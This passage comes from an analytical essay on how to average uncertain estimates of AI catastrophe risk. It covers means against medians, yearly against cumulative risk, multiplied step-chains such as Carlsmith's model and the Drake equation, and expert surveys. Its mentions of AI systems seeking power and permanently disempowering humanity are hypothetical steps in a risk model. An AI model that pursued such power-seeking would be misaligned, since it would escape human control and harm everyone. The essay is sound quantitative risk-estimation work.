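Every hypothesis puts the total at 30%, so the assessor has no doubt about the overall risk, but the median for each pathway is zero. If an organisation gave each pathway to a separate team and asked for medians, it would receive three zeros and might conclude that there was nothing to worry about. The means are 10% each and add up to 30%, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

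The zeros make the example extreme, but the result holds without them. If each hypothesis gives 0.1% to the two pathways it considers unlikely, each pathway has a median of 0.1% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.75%. Summed across pathways, these give 0.3% and about 2.2%, while the true total is 30.2%.

The medians for separate pathways can also add up to more than the total risk. Suppose each of three hypotheses assigns 40% to two of the three pathways and zero to the third, with a different pathway at zero each time. The total risk is 80% under every hypothesis. But each pathway has a median of 40%, so the medians add up to 120%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events.

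### The case for reporting the whole distribution

Bates accepts that his distribution has a mean, but he argues that means mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. One reason he gives is that the mean may not describe any world we are likely to live in. For the assessor with five equally credible values from 0.001% to 10%, the mean is 2.2%, but none of the five hypotheses implies a risk near that. Bates compares this to a shop ordering trousers to fit the average person, who has 1.97 legs because some people have one leg or none.

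His more practical reason is that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different policies. If the risk is high, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid it. If it is low, they might handle it as he says they handle natural pandemics, by relying mostly on trust and committing large resources if something goes wrong. A policy designed for the average risk could be too weak for a high-risk world and needlessly costly for a low-risk one. Bates therefore wants funders to prepare separate strategies and to spend much more on finding out which world we are in.

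Risk analysts have long preferred distributions to single figures. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence, because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor accident. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, likewise describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. Much of this preference concerns how bad the outcome could be, so it applies less to an event such as human extinction, which either happens or doesn't. But a distribution over its probability still contains information that the mean leaves out.

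Bates illustrates the value of that information with a house that may have faulty wiring. An estate agent says that houses in the area have about a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then says that the risk is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. The two statements are consistent if the owner thinks there is about an 18% chance that Smith did the work.

Suppose, using invented prices, that the owner will stay for one more year, a fire would cost $100,000, and rewiring costs $8,000 and lowers the risk to 1%. Doing nothing costs $10,000 on average and rewiring costs $9,000, including the remaining fire risk, so the owner should rewire. But if they can first find out who did the wiring, they can rewire only if it was Smith, and the average cost falls to about $2,500. The information is worth up to $6,500. If every house in the area had a 10% risk whoever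 wired it, the same information would be worth nothing, and the mean would still be 10%. Howard adds that knowing the definitive number is never worth more than knowing in advance whether the event will happen.

The spread also shows how far new evidence would move the estimate. Pearl describes a defective machine whose coins are 49% double-headed, 49% double-tailed and 2% fair. Someone who takes a coin from it should put the probability of heads at 50%, the same as for an ordinary coin. After one toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next is 99% for the machine's coin and still 50% for the ordinary one. If the next toss of the machine's coin lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the probability returns to 50%.

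None of this is a reason to replace the mean in the final decision. The house owner compares average costs both before and after learning about Smith. They need the distribution to decide whether to investigate, and to work out the new mean once they have. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* goes further and disputes the standard advice that risk analysts should always display their uncertainty about probabilities. It argues that describing this uncertainty has no value when someone must take a final action on the information available now. A company that has to decide today whether to release a system is close to that position, but a government that can fund research and revise its rules later is not. Bates's advice to funders mostly concerns decisions like the government's.

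The distribution can also affect how much good a given effort does. Suppose one person is certain that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50%, and another thinks it equally likely to be 1% or 99%, so both have a mean of 50%. If safety work shifts the log odds by a small fixed amount, it lowers the probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at both 1% and 99%. The first person should expect the work to lower the risk by about 25 times as much as the second should. Both would measure the benefit by the change in the mean, but they need the full distribution to compute that change.

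As a commenter on Bates's essay pointed out, the calculation is valid only if the hypotheses describe things that the work cannot change. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that a safe AGI is almost impossible to build. If that reflects a fact of nature, safety work probably achieves little. But if it reflects the chance that AGI will be within reach of many developers who can't afford safety teams, policy could lower the 75%, and the work might be very valuable.

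The example of the dangerous ball showed that one overall probability can fit very different spreads, so the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends even more on the choice of hypotheses. Pearl still leaves a lot of choice but narrows it by excluding facts that are consequences of the event, such as the ringing of a hidden bell that sounds if a coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would tell us how the coin landed, but knowing that the bell is there makes nobody less confident that the coin is fair.

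### Ten billion civilisations or none

Bates borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains the paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on civilisations in the Milky Way. God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, so an empty sky looks like a paradox. Alexander writes that "in this case the mean is meaningless", because an empty sky only shows that the coin landed tails.

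He is right about this mean, but it is the mean number of civilisations. The probability that any exist is 100% if the coin lands heads and 0% if it lands tails, so the mean probability is 50%. That is the correct probability that we are not alone, and it explains why an empty sky is unsurprising.

An expected number can differ from a probability because a number can be greater than 1. If the coin lands heads, the ten billion civilisations count ten billion times towards the expected number but only once towards the probability that there are any. A catastrophe by 2100 either happens or doesn't, so it counts as 1 or 0, and its expected value is its probability. A commenter on Bates's essay wrote that if God's coin decided between a 3% and a 33% chance of extinction, the probability of extinction would be 18%. The trousers analogy is similarly misleading because trousers have to fit one customer's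 legs, but a probability doesn't have to match any particular hypothesis.

The apparent paradox arises from averaging too early. A standard formula gives the chance of finding no civilisations as $e^{-N}$, where $N$ is the expected number. With $N$ at five billion, that chance is practically zero. Applying the formula separately to each result of the coin toss gives practically zero for heads and 100% for tails, which averages to 50%. Alexander reports that, with realistic inputs, multiplying the best estimates gives a chance of less than one in a million billion billion billion that we are alone in the galaxy. The method of Sandberg and colleagues, which keeps the uncertainty until the end, gives about one in three.

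### From the risk in one year to the risk in a hundred

Averaging too early also distorts conversions between yearly and cumulative risk. Suppose that AI has the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and that an assessor's belief about this yearly rate $r$ is log-uniform between $a$, one in a million, and $b$, 10%. For any given $r$, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is $1-(1-r)^n$. The assessor should work this out for each possible $r$ and then average. The expression can be rewritten as $r$ times the sum of $(1-r)^k$ for $k$ from 0 to $n-1$, so the $r$ cancels with the one in the log-uniform density:

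$$P_n = \frac{1}{\ln(b/a)} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{(1-a)^k - (1-b)^k}{k}$$

The table compares this with two shortcuts, which take the mean or median yearly rate and compound it as if it were known.

| Years | Averaged over all rates | Mean rate, compounded | Median rate, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87% | 0.87% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 8.4% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 25% | 58% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 99.98% | 27% |

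The mean rate is the right figure for one year, but compounding it over a century gives more than twice the correct probability, because the risk over a century levels off towards 100% as the yearly rate rises. Raising the yearly rate tenfold, from 1% to 10%, only raises that risk from 63% to almost 100%. High rates therefore contribute much more to the average rate than to the average risk over a century. When a function levels off like this, its average value is lower than its value at the average input, a result called Jensen's inequality.

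If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the risk over 100 years is either 0% or 87%, which averages 43%. Compounding the average yearly risk of 1% gives 63% instead.

Compounding the median yearly rate gives the median 100-year risk, because a higher yearly rate always means a higher cumulative risk. Someone who works with medians can therefore switch between periods without averaging. But the 3.1% is only a median, and the probability of a catastrophe within the century is 25%. Yearly rates between 1% and 10% have a fifth of the weight and account for about 18 of those 25 percentage points.

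Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the yearly rate is low. The chance of going 100 years without one is almost 100% if the rate is one in a million, 37% if it is 1%, and about 0.003% if it is 10%. To update after such a century, the assessor multiplies the weight on each rate by the chance of 100 years without a catastrophe at that rate, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The mean yearly rate falls from 0.87% to about 0.11%, and the median falls from 0.032% to about 0.0075%. The risk over the next 100 years is then 8%, compared with 25% for the first century.

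A catastrophe would have the opposite effect. Howard calculated that when one nuclear plant in a group with a low failure rate fails, the probability that another will fail can rise significantly. With the log-uniform belief, a catastrophe in the first year would raise the mean rate for the second year from 0.87% to 5%. This could apply to an AI catastrophe defined as mass death, but not to extinction. Under the same belief, the chance of a catastrophe in both of the first two years is about six times the square of the mean rate. Howard showed that the probability of a given number of events in $n$ trials generally depends on the averages of $r$, $r^2$ and so on up to $r^n$, so the mean of $r$ is enough only for a single trial.

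Compounding the mean would be correct if each year's risk were independent. With a fresh draw from the same log-uniform distribution every year, the 100-year risk would be 58%. AI probably falls somewhere between a fixed risk and a fresh draw each year. The difficulty of making a system pursue its designers' aims may be a lasting feature of the technology, but companies keep building more capable systems, and weak systems having been harmless is little evidence that much stronger ones will be. Nobody would be around to observe a century that ended in extinction, and philosophers disagree about whether this weakens the evidence from survival.

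Converting a cumulative figure back into a yearly one raises the same problem. A constant yearly rate of 0.29% produces a 25% risk over 100 years. That rate is a third of the assessor's actual risk for the first year and about two and a half times their risk for year 101, given no catastrophe by then.

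## Chains of uncertain steps

Many estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from listing the steps that must all happen, estimating how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. If the estimate for every step is uncertain, the mean of the product can be many times its median, even when this is not true of any single step.

### Six steps at 10%, 50% or 90%

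Suppose that a catastrophe requires six steps, and that for each one the assessor finds probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% equally credible. Each step then has a mean of 50% and a median of 50%. Suppose also that the uncertainties are independent, so that learning the true figure for one step would tell the assessor nothing about the others. The mean of the product then equals the product of the means. For two steps, with possible values $p_i$ and $q_j$ and weights $w_i$ and $v_j$,

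$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i v_j \, p_i q_j = \Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_j q_j\Big)$$

If six steps each have a mean probability of 50% and the uncertainties about them are independent, the mean probability that all six happen is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. The mean would be the same if every step were known to have a probability of exactly 50%, so the amount of independent uncertainty about the steps does not affect it.

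Uncertainty about the steps lowers the median. If each of six steps could have a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, there are $3^6 = 729$ equally credible combinations, and the median combination gives a probability of 0.2%, compared with 1.6% if every step is 50%. Low values reduce a product more than high values raise it. Replacing a 50% step with a 10% step divides the product by 5, but replacing it with a 90% step multiplies the product by only 1.8. One step at 10% and one at 90% therefore multiply to 9%, while two steps at 50% multiply to 25%.

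The geometric mean is also 0.2%, because each of the six steps has a geometric mean of 35.6%, and $0.356^6$ is 0.2%. The mean of a single step is 1.41 times its geometric mean, and each further independent step multiplies this ratio by 1.41. The ratio is 2.8 for three steps, 7.7 for six and 30 for ten.

Only 64 of the 729 combinations have no step at 10%. They have 9% of the total weight but account for 66% of the mean. About 78% of combinations give a probability at or below the mean.

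### Steps whose probabilities rise and fall together

Independence is a strong assumption. If advanced AI turns out to be hard to control in the laboratory, it may also be hard to contain after release, so a high probability at one step is evidence for a high probability at the next. For two steps with uncertain probabilities $p$ and $q$, the mean of the product is

$$E[pq] = E[p]\,E[q] + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$$

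where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together. In the extreme case, a single unknown fact sets all six steps at 10%, all at 50% or all at 90%. The product is then one in a million, 1.6% or 53%, and the mean is 18%. The table also shows two intermediate cases, in which steps are fully linked within a group and independent between groups.

| Links between the six steps | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
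|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Three linked pairs | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Two linked groups of three | 8.1% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| All linked | 18% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The assessor's belief about each step is the same in every row, but the mean varies by a factor of almost 12, and the median follows no simple pattern. The geometric mean stays the same because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the steps' probabilities, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the steps are linked. An assessor therefore has to decide how strong the links are to calculate the mean, but not to calculate the geometric mean.

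An assessor who gives one number per step can still allow for links between steps by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If all six steps are linked, the first has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the 90% hypothesis becomes more credible and the 10% hypothesis less so, which raises the probability of the second step to 71%. The remaining steps come out at 80%, 84%, 87% and 88%, and the six numbers multiply to 18%. An assessor who judges each step in isolation answers 50% each time and gets 1.6%, because those answers ignore what the earlier steps would have revealed.

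### The Fermi paradox

Sandberg and colleagues made this kind of calculation well known by applying it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy has so many stars yet shows no sign of other civilisations. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of planets on which life arises. Most enter a single best guess for each factor.

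In a simplified example from the paper, nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star, and every value from 0 to 0.2 is equally credible for each factor. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that implies 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about $10^{-44}$. Sandberg and colleagues instead repeatedly drew the nine factors at random from their ranges and found an empty galaxy in 21% of the draws. The mean is still 100 civilisations, because the factors are independent, but the median is only about nine.

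For the real equation, they started from the dozens of published estimates, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations. They split each estimate into its factors, picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the picks and repeated this many times. The results, which they call synthetic point estimates, have a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, with a 30% chance of fewer than one. A product of values from different researchers can be far lower than any single researcher's published estimate, and the low tail covers more than 30 orders of magnitude.

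Sandberg and colleagues then replaced the published values with their own range for each factor, which produced the mean of 27 million and the median of 0.32 mentioned earlier. The change halved the mean but divided the median by about 300, mainly because they considered it credible that life almost never begins. Even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, their range for how often life begins still gave a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation.

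The calculation treats the factors as independent. Sandberg and colleagues tested two ways the factors might be linked, including bursts of radiation that could affect many planets at once, and found modest effects. They also note that a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. The lognormal approximation can be inaccurate when a chain is short. For the six steps at 10%, 50% or 90%, a lognormal with the right median and spread would have a mean of 2.7%, while the exact mean is 1.6%.

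### From the Fermi paradox to AI

*Dissolving AI Risk* applied this method to AI in 2022. Bates posted it online under the name Froolow. He wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. He searched two forums for models that list the steps to an AI catastrophe and give a probability for each. He found one, by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, and ten reviews of it in which the reviewers gave their own probabilities.

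Carlsmith estimates the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He assigns a probability to each of six steps: (1) building advanced AI systems of the relevant kind becomes feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that pursue their designers' aims are much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

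The Future Fund had asked a different question, about the risk from an out-of-control AGI if someone builds one. Bates therefore dropped the feasibility step and added one that excludes catastrophes caused by people who deliberately give an AGI a destructive task. He gave the new version to his 42 respondents, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table gives the average answer for each step (the geometric mean of odds), assuming the earlier steps have happened.

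| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AGI that pursues its designers' aims is much harder to build than attractive AGI that doesn't | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
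| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The 18.7% figure ignores uncertainty. To include it, Bates followed Sandberg and colleagues and built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each of which combined one randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first question with another's answer to the second, and so on. The forecasts had a simple mean of about 9.6%, a median close to 3% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. About 5% of them were at 50% or more. The 7.6% of forecasts above 35% alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the mean.

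Bates gives the example of six steps at 60%, which multiply to about 5%. If four steps are at 60%, the fifth is at 10% and the sixth is certain, the product is only about 1%. He concludes that high and low draws do not cancel out, and that people who ignore this overestimate the risk. This is true of the median and the geometric mean, but in the simple mean of the product, high and low draws cancel exactly if the steps are independent.

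This changes how one should read the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. Bates attributes it to uncertainty, but two changes of average account for it. A commenter pointed out that the mean of the synthetic forecasts had to approach the product of the simple mean answers to each question. Bates checked, and that product was 9.74%, almost the same as the simulated mean. The 18.7% is higher because he had averaged each step by its odds, which gives answers very close to 100% much more influence. The drop from 18.7% to 9.7% thus comes from averaging each step differently, and the drop from 9.7% to 1.6% comes from summarising the final distribution by its geometric mean of odds. (The simple mean is the one that answers the question "how likely is it?".)

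The low figure also depends on a few extreme answers. Another commenter suggested leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and when Bates did so, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. After that, only the question about disempowering humanity still had answers that differed by an order of magnitude. Bates considered this sensitivity an important limitation that he had overlooked.

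He also checked that the method produces no skew when uncertainty is small. He changed each of Carlsmith's probabilities by a random amount of up to 1% and ran the simulation again, and the forecasts stayed at Carlsmith's estimate.

### Mixing answers from different people

Drawing each step from a different person treats the steps as independent, an assumption that a commenter questioned with an example. Aida gives each of the six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each 99%, so Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. The commenter combined these in two ways, which gave 47% and 0.4%, and attributed the low figure to either taking the geometric mean or splitting the estimate into steps. These are separate operations. Taking the geometric mean of the two overall odds gives 0.4%, while drawing each step at random from either person gives 2.6% on average.

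Someone who thinks that either Aida or Bjorn is right about everything, with equal credence in each, should put the risk at 47%, the simple mean of the two totals. The 0.4% is the geometric mean of odds of the same two totals. It differs from 47% only because it is a different kind of average, and it involves no assumption about independence. The third figure treats the steps as independent, so that Aida might be right about one and Bjorn about the next. Each step then has a mean probability of 54.5%, and multiplying six of them gives 2.6%. This is lower than 47% because it ignores the correlation between each person's answers.

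The commenter thought that Aida and Bjorn probably disagree because they see the world differently in general, so anyone who found that Bjorn was wrong about the first step should also trust him less about the rest. Drawing the probability of each step independently leaves this out. Bates called the objection the strongest one against his method. He replied that the answers in his survey were correlated more often than chance would predict, but that most of the correlation involved the step about how hard it is to build an AGI that pursues its designers' aims. Someone else objected that he should have measured correlation between the logarithms of the probabilities, not between the probabilities themselves, because the method multiplies them.

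As a more direct check, a third commenter proposed multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and comparing the results with the synthetic forecasts.

| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | about 9.6% | about 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the mean, so the links between those answers matter. Bates accepted that his method may have lowered the result by about half, but thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude. The geometric mean of odds changes much less, as expected, because the geometric mean of probabilities would be identical in both columns if the data were complete. It still changes because some respondents left questions blank and, to a small extent, because it averages odds instead of probabilities.

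Whether to keep the links between a person's answers depends on where they come from. Mixing different people's answers might remove an error if optimistic people give low answers throughout because of a general mood, but it discards what they know if they have noticed a fact that affects every step. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Bates also asked his respondents directly for the overall probability, and the geometric mean of odds of their answers was 23.2%. Multiplying each respondent's own estimates for the steps and averaging the products in the same way gives 2.3%, about ten times lower. Bates instead compared the 23.2% with the 18.7% and took their closeness as a sign that the answers were consistent.

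One explanation is that people find the steps harder to judge than the overall probability. A commenter on the essay suspected that many respondents choose numbers near 50% because anything more extreme feels overconfident, or fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Both habits lower the product of the step probabilities. Another explanation is that the direct answers are too high because people forget how many things have to go wrong. Bates favours the second, though nothing in the survey supports it over the first.

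### Chains in which every defence must hold

A chain of necessary steps can only reduce the probability. Each uncertain step the modeller adds lowers the median, and a step that isn't really necessary lowers the mean as well. Bates acknowledges a version of this objection that critics had raised against the Fermi calculation, which, for example, counts only life on planets although life might also begin on moons.

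Several commenters thought Carlsmith's model had the same fault. One argued that the incentive step is unnecessary because people would build AGI out of curiosity if nothing else. The same commenter argued that the difficulty step is unnecessary because someone would try a careless design even if a safe one were easy. Setting both steps to 100% raises the product of the averages from 18.7% to 26%.

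Bates tried a shorter model with four steps, which gave a lower probability that the risk is very low but almost the same geometric mean of odds. That test doesn't fully answer the objection, because he merged pairs of steps by multiplying their probabilities instead of removing any steps. Merging makes the steps within each pair correlated, and correlation has little effect on the geometric mean.

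The gap between mean and median reverses if safety, rather than catastrophe, depends on a chain of uncertain steps. Suppose humanity is safe only if six separate defences all hold, and each is equally likely to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of holding. The probability of safety has a mean of 1.6% and a median of 0.2%, so the probability of catastrophe has a mean of 98.4% and a median of 99.8%. A commenter predicted that a survey built on this kind of model would have produced a much higher risk estimate than Bates's did, and thought that estimate would be just as biased.

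*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines another layered model, from *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Such models resemble the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which harm gets through only if the holes in every layer of protection line up. Grossi argues that if we have no reason to favour one answer over another at each layer, the relationships between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

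A simple calculation, separate from Grossi's own argument, shows how a relation between layers can have this effect. Suppose there are four layers, and someone who knows nothing about any of them gives each a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four happen with a probability of 6.25%. But suppose instead that the layers share one unknown failure rate, and that every value of this rate between 0% and 100% is equally credible. Each layer considered alone still has a 50% chance of failing. The probability that all four fail is now the mean of the fourth power of the rate:

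$$\int_0^1 p^4 \, dp = \frac{1}{5}$$

The mean is 20%, more than three times the earlier answer. The median is still 6.25%, the fourth power of the median rate. To get an overall probability, someone who has "no idea" how likely each layer is to fail therefore also has to say how far the layers might fail for the same reason.

Grossi also separates risk from two kinds of uncertainty that affect any estimate of doom. Option uncertainty is doubt about what an action would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether we have listed all the possible situations. A wide range on one of the steps doesn't represent either kind. Bates's simulation varies only the numbers in a fixed chain, and he says his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about its structure, including that only one AGI is ever built. If people build many, and containing one doesn't guarantee containing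 the next, the six steps would have to be repeated for each.

### Simulating the harm from cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses chains for a narrower and better documented kind of harm. Its nine models, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI and co-authors, estimate the economic damage from attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. None of these attacks is an AI catastrophe in the sense of extinction or disempowerment, but the models are useful here because they carry experts' uncertainty through a chain while avoiding some of the problems above. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

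Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success itself depends on a chain of steps. These steps are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. The team assumes that every tactic in the model has to succeed.

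To avoid unnecessary steps, the team leaves out any tactic whose failure wouldn't clearly stop the attack. If a tactic includes several techniques, the team can also model it as succeeding when any one of them works. Experts give a single probability for all the times an attacker uses a tactic in one attack, because a method that worked once will probably work again, and treating each use as independent would overstate the attack's difficulty.

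Experts give a central estimate and a confidence interval for each quantity at several levels of AI capability. The team fits a distribution to each answer. For each expert, it then runs a simulation that draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. It combines the results for all the experts into a mixture distribution. This procedure would not multiply Aida's answers by Bjorn's, so the mixture would keep both of their totals. Bates's procedure would mostly produce chains that neither of them believes.

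The team mainly reports expected annual damage in dollars, which is a mean, and compares AI capability levels by the proportional increase in that damage. It found an increase in seven of the nine models for the best AI systems at the time, and a larger increase for systems able to solve every task in the two benchmarks used. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Nine human experts estimated the quantities in one of the models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Because the first three have no upper limit, it matters whether they are linked. Suppose an expert's belief about each is lognormal, with a 95th percentile ten times the 5th. The mean of their product is then 2.1 times the median if the three are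 independent, and 9.1 times the median if they rise and fall together.

Expected damage can also rise partly because experts become less certain. The experts disagreed more about AI's effect when the benchmark tasks were harder. If an expert's estimate is lognormal and its median stays the same, widening the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles from one order of magnitude to two makes the mean 2.1 times as high. The team also asked language models to play the part of experts. These simulated experts were less uncertain than the humans and predicted a lower total risk, and both differences grew with AI capability. Their narrower ranges may explain some of the lower totals.

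## What surveys report, and how to pool people who disagree

Most published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from asking each member of a group for one overall number and reporting an average of the answers, which is simpler than estimating a chain of steps. The gap between the mean and the median then reflects disagreement within the group, not any one person's uncertainty. In the surveys that publish both, this gap is far smaller than in the log-uniform and lognormal examples.

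### Surveys that publish a mean and a median

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. In its general question about catastrophe, AI Impacts asks how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or cause a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, with no end date.

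*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the previous round, from October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses that round's answers to the general question. The last row of the table comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety.

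| Respondents | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no end date | a share of 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% | 1.8 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Same question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% | 1.4 |

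The attendees' figures are not directly comparable with the researchers'. The attendees' question doesn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers invited people who already took such risks seriously. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was significantly likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

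The ratio of mean to median can be unstable. In the researchers' survey it fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2024, mostly because the median doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at one of them for years and then jump to the next when a few respondents change their minds.

The wording of the question can have the same effect. AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions at random: a general one, one about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and one limited to the next 100 years. In December 2024, 1,489 people answered one of the three, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

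A similar thing happened in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, says that one of the four questions about such outcomes had a median of 10% and the other three had medians of 5%. The 51% must come from the question with the 10% median. The difference between 38% and 51% of respondents is moderate, but the median doubles.

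AI Impacts argues that the three versions together give a lower limit for the general risk. A risk within 100 years can't be greater than the risk over all time, and a risk from loss of control can't be greater than the risk from AI in general. So if the median answer to each version is at least 5%, the group's median for the general risk should be at least 5% too.

### Forecasting panels that publish medians

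The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round from May and June 2026, in which a catastrophe meant an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave one probability for a world where AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

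In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters exchanged arguments over several months. The tournament covered the same kind of mass death and also human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the tournament's medians for AI in a post co-written with the institute.

| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
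| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 2026 figures are conditional on a scenario, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the experts have become more or less worried since 2022. An individual expert could combine their two answers by weighting each by the probability of its scenario and adding the results, along with weighted answers for any scenarios in between. The group's medians can't be combined this way, because the median expert may be a different person for each scenario.

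The institute faced the same problem when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share from each respondent's answers and took the median of those shares, 67%, rather than dividing one median by the other. The two methods give the same result here, but they don't always.

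In 2022, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For smaller harms, superforecasters can give the higher estimate. In 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

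### Why the mean and median are closer in surveys

A log-uniform belief between one in a million and 10% has a mean 27 times its median, but the largest ratio in the surveys above is 3.2. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a group with a median of 10% can't have a mean above 55%. If the median is 25%, as it was for the summit attendees, the mean can be at most 2.5 times the median.

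The bigger reason is that few respondents give very small numbers. When a survey asks for a percentage, most people choose a whole one, and the whole percentages above zero cover just two orders of magnitude. A log-uniform distribution from 1% to 100% resembles the researchers' answers of December 2024 quite well:

| | Log-uniform from 1% to 100% | AI researchers, three versions combined |
|---|---|---|
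| Share at 10% or more | 50% | 51% |
| Share at 25% or more | 30% | 26% |
| Mean | 21.5% | 18.2% |

The median of this log-uniform distribution is 10%, so the ratio of its mean to its median is 2.2. If the same distribution extended down to one in a million, its median would be 0.1% and its mean 7.2%, a ratio of 72. The survey's low ratio therefore depends on few people giving answers far below 1%.

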